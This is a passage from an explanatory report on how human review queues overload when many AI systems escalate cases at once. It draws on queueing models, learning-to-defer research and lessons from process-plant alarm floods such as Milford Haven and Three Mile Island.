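*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 such failures at 11 organisations, found by searching public incident reports. Repeated requests sustained more than half of them. Some began with a surge in demand and others with a loss of capacity, such as a power failure. Either can happen to a review queue, as Waymo and YouTube found.

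Huang and colleagues also explain why engineers leave their systems exposed to overload. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache (a fast store of recent answers) handles 90% of them. This saves a lot of money, but when the cache fails, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. Human reviewers depend on AI systems in the same way. In the example, 20 reviewers are enough only because the AI systems decide 99% of the 16,000 cases that arrive each hour.

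In computing, the extra work sometimes comes from a server slowing down under load, and something similar happens when people provide the service. *The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems* (Selen, Adan and colleagues, 2015) cites substantial evidence from health care that patients who wait too long need more treatment, which then delays other patients. *Service systems with slowdowns* (Dong, Feldman and Yom-Tov, 2015) found in a mathematical analysis that a service that slows down enough when congested can switch at random between good and overloaded periods, even if average demand doesn't change. The software engineer Marc Brooker (2021) argued that the original paper overstated its novelty, because people in health care and operations research already knew about such problems.

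People have some advantages over servers. A reviewer may recognise a repeat and close it in seconds, and an answer to the first request can settle the later copies. A late answer may also still be useful, whereas a computer often discards it. These advantages depend on the queue software. If it gives each repeat a new case number and sends it to a different reviewer, nobody will notice the repetition.

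Withdrawing abandoned requests did not restore normal service in Zhang and Wang's experiment. When senders repeated requests without withdrawing the old ones, the computer delivered none of the requests that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge. Withdrawing each request as soon as its sender gave up raised this to between 12% and 38%. The computer had often started on a request before the sender withdrew it, so that work was wasted. A reviewer halfway through a file would lose time in the same way. Attaching each repeat to the original request worked much better. As long as the computer kept working on the original, every request got an answer, though some were late.

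The most common fix in Huang and colleagues' cases, used in more than 55% of them, was to reduce the load directly, for example by dropping requests. This is harder to copy in a review queue, because a dropped escalation leaves a doubtful case with nobody to decide it, which is worse than briefly annoying someone whose web page doesn't load.

### When mistakes return to the same reviewers

Hurried reviews can also add to the queue, because a case with a missed error may come back as a complaint, an appeal or a repair. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modeled this for workplaces where AI drafts an answer and a person checks it. Reviewing drafts and correcting missed errors both use the same limited human attention.

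In the model, a reviewer spends time r on each draft. With probability p an error gets through and later takes R of someone's time, on average. Longer reviews lower p, but each extra minute helps less than the one before, and some errors escape however long the review is. If λ tasks arrive per hour and the team can supply C hours of attention per hour, the queue is stable only if

λ × (r + p × R) < C

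This condition requires utilisation to stay below 1, counting the time taken up by mistakes. It applies when every task starts with an AI draft. If people do some tasks from scratch, the average must also include the time those tasks take.

Returned decisions reduce the capacity of the 20 reviewers, who together have 1,200 minutes an hour for review. Suppose that 10% of their decisions come back and that each takes 20 minutes to correct. The average case then takes seven minutes instead of five, so capacity falls from 240 cases an hour to 171, and utilisation on an ordinary day is 0.93. In the crisis, spending 75 seconds on each case would use all the available time, so the reviewers would keep pace only if no mistakes came back.

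Working faster can still help, up to a point. If reviewers cut their time per case from five minutes to two and a half, they gain capacity as long as the share of decisions that come back rises by less than 12.5 percentage points. Beyond that, correcting the extra mistakes takes more time than the reviewers saved. In *When to Use Speedup*, Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar (2014) studied the same trade-off with hospital intensive care in mind, where a patient who leaves early may have to return. In their model, speeding up stabilizes some overloaded services but makes some stable ones unstable. Because returned cases arrive later, a manager may see the queue shorten at first and conclude that the faster pace is working.

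Bartolucci and Vivo also conclude that AI drafts let an overloaded team keep up only if checking and correcting them takes less human time than doing the task by hand, and only if the team uses them for enough of its tasks. In one of their illustrations, a task takes an hour by hand and 0.85 hours with AI, including corrections. If tasks arrive 10% faster than the team can handle by hand, about 61% of them must go through AI for the queue to become stable. If they arrive more than about 18% faster than the team can handle by hand, even using AI for all of them is not enough.

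A stable queue can still be slow. In the same illustration, AI shortens the average task but makes task times much less predictable, because a few missed errors take hours to correct. These long tasks hold up everything behind them, so waits are longer with AI than without it until the manual team is about 76% busy.

More worryingly, the model predicts that even a reviewer who is neither tired nor careless will check fewer drafts when the queue is long. Each minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so a reviewer who wants to limit the total harm will check less. In one calculation, when risky drafts became more common, the reviewer's best response was to check only drafts with at least a 33% chance of containing an error, up from 11%.

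Bartolucci and Vivo chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not test the model on a real workplace. They also left out repeated requests, though they suggest adding them as an extension. On an ordinary day in the example, 160 cases at seven minutes each need 1,120 of the 1,200 available minutes. If systems send an average of 1.2 requests per case and each repeat takes as long as a first request, the team needs 1,344 minutes, so the queue grows even without a crisis.

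## How should an AI system choose what to defer when reviewers are scarce?

When reviewers are scarce, an AI system should send them the cases where a person's answer is likely to prevent the most harm, and send fewer as the backlog grows. Researchers have developed several rules for doing this, which do much better in tests than ignoring the queue. But the rules depend on a rough estimate of how often the system is right, and a crisis can change that rate without warning.

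### A fixed price for asking

The classical rule comes from C. K. Chow, who asked in papers of 1957 and 1970 when a program that reads characters should decline to guess. Chow put a fixed price on asking a person and compared it with the expected cost of a mistake. Write h for the probability that the system's answer is right, c for the cost of a wrong answer and d for the price of asking. The system should defer when

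c × (1 − h) > d, which is the same as h < 1 − d/c

An AI system should defer a decision when its probability of being correct is below 1 − d/c, where d is the cost of a review and c is the cost of a wrong decision. If a review costs an insurer £10 and a wrong decision costs £100, the threshold is 90%. When the system has a 70% chance of deciding such a claim correctly, the expected loss without a review is £30, so a £10 review is worth paying for. If a mistake would cost £1,000, the threshold rises to 99%. An insurer that uses 90% for every claim will send its reviewers too many small claims and too few large ones.

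Chow's rule accounts for the machine's chance of error but not the reviewer's. David Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer in 2018 to include both, as Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) recount in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Madras's team trained the model and the deferral rule together, counting the errors of both model and reviewer. If the reviewer is right with probability e, asking is worthwhile only when c × (e − h) > d. With a reviewer who is right 75% of the time, the software should decide the 70% claim itself, because asking would save £5 on average and cost £10.

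Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed in 2020 that the formula Madras's team minimised in training could lead to the wrong deferral rule even with unlimited data, and they replaced it. They also argued that the model should specialise in the cases it will keep, even if it gets worse at the others. Alves and colleagues object that this makes the system fragile when people are unavailable, because the model must then decide the cases it was trained to defer.

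Using a fixed penalty for each deferral also assumes that a reviewer is always free. In the example of 1,000 AI systems and 20 reviewers, every system's threshold would stay the same during the crisis, and 960 escalations an hour would keep reaching a team that can judge 240. Having several reviewers doesn't solve this. If each case goes to the reviewer most likely to get it right, and one reviewer is the best at everything, that reviewer receives every deferred case.

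### Giving each reviewer a limit

Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, divide cases into batches, each covering a period such as a working day, and limit how many cases each reviewer can take per batch. One model estimates how likely the software is to be right about each case, and another does the same for each reviewer. A solver then looks for the assignment with the highest expected number of correct decisions that keeps every reviewer within their limit.

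Planning a whole batch of cases together can produce more correct decisions than assigning them one at a time. For example, reviewers A and B each have time for one case. A would get the first case right 95% of the time and the second 90% of the time, while B's figures are 90% and 60%. If each case in turn goes to the best reviewer still free, A takes the first and B the second, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Giving the first case to B and the second to A raises the expected number to 1.80.

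The researchers tested the method on a public set of one million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. One model flagged suspicious applications, and the method then divided the flagged cases among a second model and nine simulated fraud analysts. The researchers tested six combinations of alert volume and error costs, with 25 variations of each. On average, the method reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4%. In five of the six combinations, it did significantly better than a method that sends each case to the best analyst with room left. In the sixth, it did no better than assigning cases at random.

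The rival method had the same analysts and limits, so the saving came from matching analysts to cases better. But the formula for the simulated analysts' errors didn't include workload, so the test can't show how real analysts would perform under pressure.

The method also depends on somebody setting sensible limits. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) published *FiFAR*, a dataset for testing such methods. Some of its 50 simulated analysts can be absent from a batch, and the others can have uneven limits. They point out that balancing work over a month is not the same as balancing it every day. In a surge, even a daily limit covers too long a period. The team of 20 can judge 5,760 cases in 24 hours, so a limit set at that number could let through all 3,840 escalations of a four-hour crisis as they arrived.

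*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) limits each decision-maker's long-run share of the cases, for example to 90% for a model and 10% for a person. Each decision-maker has a penalty, and a case goes to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting it. The person's penalty follows a running counter, which rises with each case the person receives and falls by the person's target share with every case that arrives, whoever gets it.

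The counter reacts within a few cases, so the person can't receive a month's share in an afternoon. However, it measures the share of cases deferred, not the number per hour. The example team can judge 240 cases an hour, which is 1.5% of the 16,000 that arrive in an ordinary hour. If 32,000 arrived, the same 1.5% would be 480 cases, twice what the team can handle. If half the reviewers were absent, someone would have to lower the target by hand, because the method treats the target as known and fixed.

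Wu and colleagues tested their method on unfamiliar data. They trained two image classifiers on medical images from different hospitals, then split the images from a third hospital between the two classifiers. The method learned which classifier suited which image, and it made fewer errors than random assignment at every division of work they tried. But it received the correct answer immediately after each decision, which made learning easier than it would be with a backlog.

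### Letting the queue set the limit

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes social media moderation software that adjusts how many cases it sends to human reviewers according to how many are already waiting. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, so its reviewers could look at only a tiny fraction of the posts.

A harmful post does damage for as long as it stays up, and removing a harmless one has a cost for as long as people would have wanted to read it. For each type of post, let r be the average loss per period if the software decides alone, ℓ the number of periods for which the post matters, and Q the number of posts of that type already waiting. The software sends a new post to the reviewers when

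β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

The left side is the loss a review could avoid, multiplied by a constant β. The right side roughly measures the delay one more case would cause. Lykouris and Weng set β to 1/√(K × L), where K is the number of types and L is the largest value of ℓ.

Suppose there are four types and every post matters for 100 periods, so that β is 0.05. For a type with an average loss of 0.8 per period, the left side is 4, and the software sends posts as long as no more than four are waiting. For a type with an average loss of 0.2, it sends posts only while no more than one is waiting. The rule needs no forecast, because the queue lengthens when more posts arrive or reviewers go home, and the software then sends fewer posts.

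The loss r depends on the stakes as well as on the software's confidence. Many platforms send reviewers the borderline posts, where the software is least sure whether to keep or remove them. But some borderline posts do little harm whether they are kept or removed, while a type of post that usually looks harmless may occasionally be very dangerous. A reviewer's time can be better spent on that type.

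Lykouris and Weng use a simple case to show why fixed thresholds fail. One post arrives every period, and the reviewer finishes one every two periods on average. Because the posts are all of the same type, a fixed threshold sends either all of them to review or none. Sending none leaves every mistake in place for as long as the post matters, while sending all of them makes the queue grow until most posts are out of date before anyone opens them. The best plan is to send about half, which a rule that responds to the queue can do.

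They also prove that the extra loss compared with an ideal plan can grow in proportion to ℓ with a fixed threshold, but grows with the square root of ℓ under their rule. They show that no rule in a broad class can avoid square-root growth.

In a simulation of 500,000 periods, an average of 60 posts arrived every 100 periods. Nine reviewers could judge about 45 of them, but for the last 1,000 of every 5,000 periods, only two reviewers were on duty, and they could judge ten. The new rule stayed close to the ideal plan throughout, while five rules that ignored the queue did much worse. One of the five used the true arrival rates and staffing levels to decide what share of each type of post to send to reviewers, but it still did much worse because it did not react to the posts waiting in the queue.

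### A threshold that falls as the backlog grows

Saketos and colleagues, whose method takes a language model's confidence from the agreement among its answers, include the queue in Chow's rule itself. Let b be the backlog and M(b) the cost of one more deferral when b cases are waiting. This cost includes the reviewer's time and the extra waiting that the new case causes. The system should defer when

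h < 1 − M(b)/c

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 100. The same case, with an accuracy of 0.70, then gets different treatment depending on the backlog:

| Backlog | Cost of one more deferral | Deferral threshold | Case with accuracy 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0.90 | Deferred |
| Long | 60 | 0.40 | Accepted |
| Full | No deferral possible | None | Accepted |

Accepting the case has an expected loss of 30. Asking a reviewer has a loss of 10 on a calm day and 60 when many others are waiting, so it is better to ask on the calm day and accept the case when many are waiting. The reviewer in Bartolucci and Vivo's model follows the same principle by checking fewer AI drafts when the queue is long.

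M(b) has a simple form when no more cases will arrive. Suppose that reviewers finish one case per round with probability μ and otherwise finish none. If a review costs a, and keeping one case waiting for a round costs k, then

M(b) = a + k × ((b + 1)/μ − 1)

Saketos and colleagues ran experiments with costs equivalent to a = 25 and k = 3 when a wrong answer costs 100, and with μ = 0.35. With these values, the formula gives a threshold of 0.69 for an empty queue and 0.09 with seven cases waiting. If more cases are on the way, each deferral may delay them too. The researchers prove that the rule's threshold is highest when the queue is empty in the final round, so with these costs the rule never defers a case with an accuracy above 0.69.

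In the experiments, two language models of different sizes answered two sets of mathematics problems and one set of medical exam questions. A simulated expert, who was always right, had a queue that held up to eight questions. Over 100,000 questions, the researchers measured how much more loss each method incurred than a rule given the true accuracy at every level of agreement.

Treating agreement as accuracy worked fairly well on the mathematics problems. On the medical questions, its extra cost was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning method, because agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers matched, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Methods that ignored the queue generally did far worse when questions could pile up, but not when the expert answered each question before the next arrived.

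The best methods also used a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, so they deferred more often while they had little evidence. A version that used the plain average could stop deferring at a confidence level after a few lucky verdicts made the model look reliable there. It then received no more verdicts at that level to correct its estimate.

When the queue is full, the system accepts every answer, even one with a 5% chance of being right, because its only choices are to answer or to ask. An insurer could also put the claim on hold. If holding a claim meant a loss of 40, the system should still accept an answer with a 70% chance of being right. But it should hold the claim if the answer has only a 30% chance, because accepting it would mean an expected loss of 70.

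### How the rules fare in a crisis

Lykouris and Weng's rule is well suited to sudden changes in the number of cases or reviewers. Their main theorem allows both to vary in any pattern, and the software gets no advance notice. It compares the rule with an ideal plan that has the same reviewers and must match the cases it sends to the time available within windows of at most w periods. The rule's average extra loss per period is at most of the order of

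w × √(K × L) + K

The guarantee compares the rule with an ideal plan that is also short of reviewers. In the example's crisis, 720 cases an hour would go without a review whichever cases were chosen. The theorem shows that the rule uses the available reviewers well, provided that each type of post stays as harmful on average as before and that reviewers always judge correctly. Lykouris and Weng leave reviewer mistakes and changes in harmfulness to future work.

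A crisis often changes the cases. Suppose answers at a certain confidence level have been right 70% of the time. In the crisis, the system's answers agree with each other as often as before, so its confidence stays the same, but only 30% of them are right. With a long backlog and a threshold of 0.40, the system accepts these answers, although it would defer them if its confidence matched their true accuracy. If all 720 unreviewed cases an hour are of this kind, errors rise from 216 an hour to 504.

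Knowing the true figure would change which 240 cases people see, though it would not give the team any more time. It might also lead the organisation to stop the systems instead of letting them act on bad answers.

The system is unlikely to detect the problem by itself, because it learns only from the cases that people review. With a threshold of 0.40, it accepts every case that it rates at 0.70, so nobody checks any of them. While the backlog stays long, the system gets no evidence that the rating is wrong.

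Old verdicts slow the correction even if reviewers start to see such cases. Suppose the 70% figure rests on 1,000 verdicts, 700 of them favourable. If the system averages all its verdicts, it needs 3,000 new ones, with 30% favourable, to bring the average down to 0.40. Those would take the whole team 12.5 hours. Saketos and colleagues' method, which uses a deliberately low estimate, would reduce this to about seven hours with the settings from their experiments, but the crisis lasts only four.

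A small random sample would work much faster. If reviewers checked 50 of the accepted cases, they would find about 15 correct answers instead of the 35 expected from the record, a gap too large to be chance. The checks would take the team less than 13 minutes. Alves and colleagues suggest giving reviewers some randomly chosen cases from time to time, both to retrain the system and to measure each person fairly. Such checks are most useful in a crisis, though it is also tempting to cancel them then because they use scarce time on cases that the system has not deferred.

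Lykouris and Weng found a related failure with new types of case. In their simulation, only text posts arrived at first, and a long queue built up. Then videos began to arrive, 95% of them harmful. The software had no data on videos and kept them all online. A standard learning method always picked the next post for review from the longer queue, so reviewers saw none of the roughly 38,000 videos. In a crisis, reviewers could likewise miss an unfamiliar kind of case that first appears when they are already busy.

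They solved this by reserving one place in the queue for a post of a type the software had too little data on, and having that post reviewed first. The software then soon learned that videos were usually harmful. The reserved place holds only one post at a time, so it has little effect on the other posts.

Even when people review the right cases, their verdicts may come too late. If the example team takes cases in order of arrival, it spends the four-hour crisis judging the 960 cases that arrived in the first hour. During the crisis, the systems therefore get no feedback on anything that happened after that hour. A rule that keeps the backlog at 40 cases would return verdicts within about ten minutes. Faster feedback is a good reason to limit deferrals, even for an organisation that doesn't mind long waits.

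#### The price of one more case

A system may also misjudge how much delay it causes by deferring a case. On an ordinary day, the example team clears a backlog of 40 cases in about half an hour. An extra case keeps the queue one case longer until it clears, which adds about half an hour of waiting in total, spread over the other cases. Four minutes into the crisis, the backlog is about the same length, but if the systems keep deferring at the same rate, the queue won't clear for another 40 hours. An extra case now adds 40 hours of waiting, about 80 times as much.

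M(b) therefore depends on what will happen next as well as on the current backlog. Saketos and colleagues calculate it from the usual pattern of arrivals and reviews. In their experiments, the system learned how often each confidence level came up by averaging over everything it had seen, and such an average changes slowly when a crisis begins. Early in a surge, M(b) would be too low and the system would defer too much. Lykouris and Weng's rule needs no forecast, but it also responds only once cases have started to pile up.

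All these methods assume that one decision-maker can see the whole queue and takes every delay into account. But the 1,000 systems in the example might belong to different departments, or to different companies that share a reviewing service. A department that sends a case at the start of the crisis gets an answer almost at once, while the 40 hours of waiting fall on everyone else. It has little reason to hold back unless the owner of the queue charges for each case or sets limits. If departments compete for reviewers' attention, each may also gain by overstating how doubtful its cases are.

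Reviewers' accuracy can also change. Saketos and colleagues, like Lykouris and Weng, assume that people always find the right answer. Alves and colleagues estimate each person's errors, but from past cases. If unfamiliar cases reduce reviewers' accuracy to 75%, the system should, as in the insurance example, keep a case it would get right 70% of the time, even on a calm day. When people do no better than the system, sending them more cases lengthens the queue without improving accuracy.

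### How often a cautious system has to ask

A separate branch of theory concerns how few questions a learning system can ask and still be safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a system whose worst mistakes are irreversible. At each step, the system either acts or asks a mentor, who immediately shows it what to do. It has to avoid catastrophe at every step, so its overall chance of staying safe is the product of its chances at each step. A system that is safe 99.9% of the time at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

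Their first result is that if a system asks about an ever smaller share of its situations, in the worst case a catastrophe becomes almost certain over time, even if the mentor would always have avoided it. This can happen when situations fall into a great many groups and an answer about one group doesn't help with the others. The system will never ask about most groups, so it has to guess.

The system can do better when the mentor's choices follow a pattern it can learn, and when an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. It then follows what it has learned, but asks the mentor before taking an action that the mentor has not chosen in a similar enough situation. It also asks at random now and then. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that over time such a system avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards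 zero.

That share may fall slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the proof limits the questions over T steps to roughly

T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2))

leaving out constants and slower-growing factors. For a million steps and n = 1, this is 100,000 questions, or 10% of the steps. For n = 10 it is about 720,000. These are upper limits, and a real system might ask much less. The limit also rises with the distance between the most different situations the system has met. A crisis brings situations unlike any before, so a system that had almost stopped asking may start again.

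*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to systems that must also do their job well where some actions permanently close off later choices. Such a system can come close to the mentor's results while asking for help less and less often. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proposes another trigger for seeking help. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the reward it expects falls too low, and takes control back once its confidence returns. An event that lowers one agent's expected reward could do the same to every agent with the same design.

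These guarantees apply to one learner whose mentor is always available and has no other learners to help. They limit how many questions the learner asks over a long period, but not when it asks them. During the crisis in the example, each AI system asks for help slightly less than once an hour. That would be a modest demand on a mentor with one learner, but together the 1,000 systems ask four times as many questions as the 20 reviewers can answer.

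## What did process plants learn from alarm floods?

Operators at refineries, chemical works and power stations have for decades faced alarms that arrive faster than they can deal with them. Engineers learned from accidents that one fault can set off hundreds of alarms, and that operators may then miss the few that matter. Researchers have since measured how many alarms a person can handle, and found that the number depends heavily on how much work each alarm takes.

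An operator in this industry runs part of a plant from a control room. An alarm is a signal, usually a sound with a flashing message, that alerts the operator to a problem needing action.

### How one fault sets off hundreds of alarms

Pipes connect the units of a plant, so a disturbance in one unit spreads to others. Suppose a pump that feeds a tank stops. The flow from the pump drops, the level in the tank falls, and the unit that draws on the tank receives too little liquid, which changes its temperature and pressure. If each of these measurements has its own alarm, the stopped pump sets off four or five alarms, and more will follow as the disturbance spreads.

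Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, trace alarm floods to two design habits. Designers set alarm limits for normal running, so when a plant leaves that state, many measurements cross their limits together. They also tend to give every measurement its own alarm, which leaves the operator to work out what the readings have in common. In a major incident at a nuclear power station, 50 to 300 alarms may arrive each minute. Even in ordinary conditions, most alarms need no response. In one study they cite, operators took action after only 7% of alarms.

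Computers made this worse. When each alarm needed its own light on a panel, designers had to choose which ones to include. With modern control software, a single temperature sensor may offer a dozen types of alarm, and an engineer can switch on each one by ticking a box, according to Hollifield in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*. A measurement that hovers around its limit can also set off the same alarm repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. Hollifield's company found that chattering accounted for 52% of all alarms in 15 projects at power plants.

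### The limits that plants set

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage them. By the usual definition, it begins when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The lower threshold for ending a flood prevents a rate that wavers around ten from counting as several floods.

Three documents set the targets that most plants use. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The International Society of Automation followed in 2009 with a standard called ISA-18.2, and IEC 62682 is the international equivalent. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a body run by the Institution of Chemical Engineers, brings their targets together:

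| Measure, for one operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, normal running | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms by priority | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | Far from these shares |

An average of one alarm every ten minutes gives the operator time to assess the problem, correct it and see the measurement recover before the next alarm. Hollifield, who sits on the ISA committee for alarm management, says an operator can manage at most two every ten minutes over the long run. Many plants exceed that. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports a study of 37 operator consoles that found an average of 2.3 every ten minutes during normal operation.

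A plant can meet its target for average alarm rate and still have serious floods. Hollifield describes a week that averaged 138 alarms a day, or 0.96 every ten minutes, which meets the target. But one flood brought 118 alarms in 40 minutes, and another 134 in 30 minutes. If the operator could handle ten alarms every ten minutes, 182 of these probably went unanswered. The two floods lasted 70 minutes in total, or 0.7% of the week, so the plant would also meet the target for time in flood. Only the limit on alarms in the busiest ten minutes would reveal the floods.

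The priority shares are meant to keep the top label useful. If five of 100 alarms are marked "high", an operator can start with those, but if 80 are, the label does little to show where to begin.

### Milford Haven, July 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire in the unit that first separates crude oil, and staff shut that unit down. The storm also disturbed the next plant in the process, run by the Pembroke Cracking Company. During the morning, staff shut down all of that plant's units except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

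*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes what happened next. A valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into the vessel. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system into the pipes leading to the flare, where the refinery burned off unwanted gas.

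The flare system was not designed for this, and about five hours after the storm first upset the plant, an outlet pipe failed at a drum on the flare line. About 20 tonnes of flammable liquid and vapour escaped, ignited about 110 metres away and exploded. The accident injured 26 people. Because the explosion had disabled the flare system, the safest course was to let the fires burn, and the last went out on Tuesday evening.

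#### What the two operators faced

Alarms had been sounding for most of that time. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* refers to a five-hour barrage. A plant could have a flood of that length every three weeks and still meet the modern target of spending less than 1% of its time in flood.

During the incident, operators received an alarm every two to three seconds, according to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Key lessons from incidents related to alarm management* (2020). In about the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators were supposed to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, according to HSE's full 1997 investigation report. That is 125 alarms per operator every ten minutes, more than 12 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins.

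The alarm priorities did not help the operators, because 87% of the system's alarms were marked high priority. Nearly all of them appeared on the same summary list, and operators could not tell which ones concerned safety. If only 5% of the 275 alarms had been high priority, the two operators would have had about 14 to look at first.

Operators began to cancel alarms because they were a nuisance, without necessarily taking in what they meant. Cancelling an alarm was supposed to show that somebody had noticed the problem, but by the end it mostly served to stop the noise.

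The control room screens also lacked an overview of the process. A display comparing what went into each vessel with what came out could have shown that one was filling up, even though the valve reading was wrong. Operators instead had to work this out from separate readings while new alarms kept interrupting them.

The flood was only one of several failures that HSE found. Maintenance was inadequate, and the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would not have opened the valve, but they would have given the operators time to question the reading or decide to shut the unit down, which would have stopped liquid flowing into the vessel. Waymo faced a similar choice between continuing and shutting down in San Francisco, where its service ran for almost an hour after requests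 from its cars surged.

Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* credits the Milford Haven accident with prompting Britain's HSE to look at alarms more critically and produce guidance. One lesson was that a plant's safety should not ultimately depend on an operator responding to an alarm.

#### Earlier and similar cases

Engineers had seen a similar failure 15 years earlier at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of its second reactor stopped, and more than 100 alarms went off within minutes. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind and at one point jammed. A relief valve had also stuck open and was letting out the reactor's cooling water. A light on the panel led operators to believe the valve had closed, just as a reading would later mislead operators about a valve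 at Milford Haven. The relief valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, and part of the reactor core melted.

Many alarms had also been lit in the control room before the accident. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that investigated it, chaired by John Kemeny, that there had never been fewer than 52. Operators therefore had to disregard dozens of alarms to do their jobs on an ordinary day.

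The same habit developed at a gas plant where an explosion later killed two people and injured eight. The IChemE Safety Centre reports that in an earlier incident, 8,500 alarms went off there during a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute. Operators routinely silenced the sound and switched the flashing lights to steady. When the screen was full, a new page hid the older alarms, so an alarm could disappear from view before anyone had dealt with it.

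### How many alarms can one person handle?

Plants had generally accepted the limits in the standards before anyone tested them thoroughly. The Center for Operator Performance, a group of plant operating companies and equipment suppliers, commissioned experiments at Louisiana State University to find out whether the limits were right.

In the first experiment, engineering and construction management students working on a simulated pipeline received 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. Their response times were the same at every rate up to 10 alarms, but significantly longer at 20. At that rate they still answered high-priority alarms faster, which delayed their responses to low-priority ones. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015) describes the same pattern and recommends no more than one alarm a minute, the rate at which a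 flood begins.

The students may have found the task harder than operators would because they were inexperienced, or easier because they had to keep up for only ten minutes. A third of their alarms were high priority, compared with about 5% in a plant that follows the standards.

The second experiment, *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp, 2011), addressed these limits. It tested 25 professional operators from pipelines and refineries. Each worked through six one-hour scenarios, with 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms every ten minutes. The alarms followed the mix of priorities that the standards recommend.

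Chemical Processing reports that the professionals took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. They protected their response to high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the rest. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, a queue of low-priority alarms built up because each new alarm took longer to assess.

If these averages measure the time spent working on an alarm, the slowdown was enough to turn a full workload into an overload, as in the queueing models where a service slows down when it is busy. At the highest rate, a new alarm arrived every 20 seconds, or 30 in ten minutes. An operator who needs 19 seconds for each can handle all 30 with half a minute to spare. At 26 seconds each, the same operator can handle only 23, which leaves seven waiting after ten minutes and about 40 after an hour.

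The professionals also repeated part of the students' experiment. At ten alarms in ten minutes, the two groups performed about equally well, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. A manager therefore could not tell from staff performance on quiet days who would cope with a crisis.

In their Chemical Processing article, David Strobhar and Craig Harvey conclude that the standards are conservative and that experienced operators could probably handle more. However, the people in these experiments only had to respond to alarms. In a real emergency, an operator also adjusts the process, talks to colleagues outside and tries to work out what has gone wrong. Strobhar and Harvey acknowledge that an alarm rate means little unless one knows what other work the operator has. The margin in the standards is a sensible allowance for that work.

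#### Seeing an alarm and dealing with it

Stanton and colleagues tested whether people notice important alarms among unimportant ones. They divided 45 volunteers into nine groups. Messages appeared on a scrolling list every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of them were targets. The volunteers sorted each message by clicking a button and compared pairs of rotated shapes when they had time.

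People detected targets less well when a message appeared every second than when one appeared every four or eight seconds. Detection did not differ significantly between the four-second and eight-second intervals. The share of messages that were targets also made no significant difference, so removing unimportant messages helped only if it slowed the stream. But the experiment had only five people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

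A message every four seconds is 150 in ten minutes, five times the rate at which the professional operators fell behind. Much of the gap is because the volunteers only had to recognise each message, while the operators also had to respond to it. A person may therefore be able to read every alarm in a flood but not have time to act on most of them.

At the simulator operators' pace of 19 seconds per alarm, the final 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have taken roughly 87 minutes of work. Two people had 11 minutes each to handle them, so they faced about four times as much work as they could do. This probably understates the overload, because it assumes that they did nothing else and that every alarm was as simple as those in the simulator.

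### What carries over to AI escalations

Escalations can arrive in floods for the same reason as alarms. A single event pushes many systems past limits that their designers set for normal conditions, and a few people have to handle all the resulting messages. In the example of 1,000 AI systems and 20 reviewers, the crisis creates about four times as much work as the reviewers can do.

An organisation should set its limit by utilisation, using the time its own cases take, rather than adopt the control-room count of ten in ten minutes. In the crisis example, each reviewer receives 48 escalations an hour, or eight in ten minutes, which would not count as a flood in a control room. But judging each case carefully takes five minutes, so two cases fully occupy a reviewer for ten minutes, and eight contain 40 minutes of work.

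Some alarms are more like escalations because the operator has to investigate the cause. Hollifield describes a tank with three pipes leading in and three leading out. If the level is too high, the operator has to work out which flow or combination of flows is responsible, and might handle only a few such alarms in an hour. By contrast, when an alarm reports that a pump has stopped, the operator restarts it or starts the spare.

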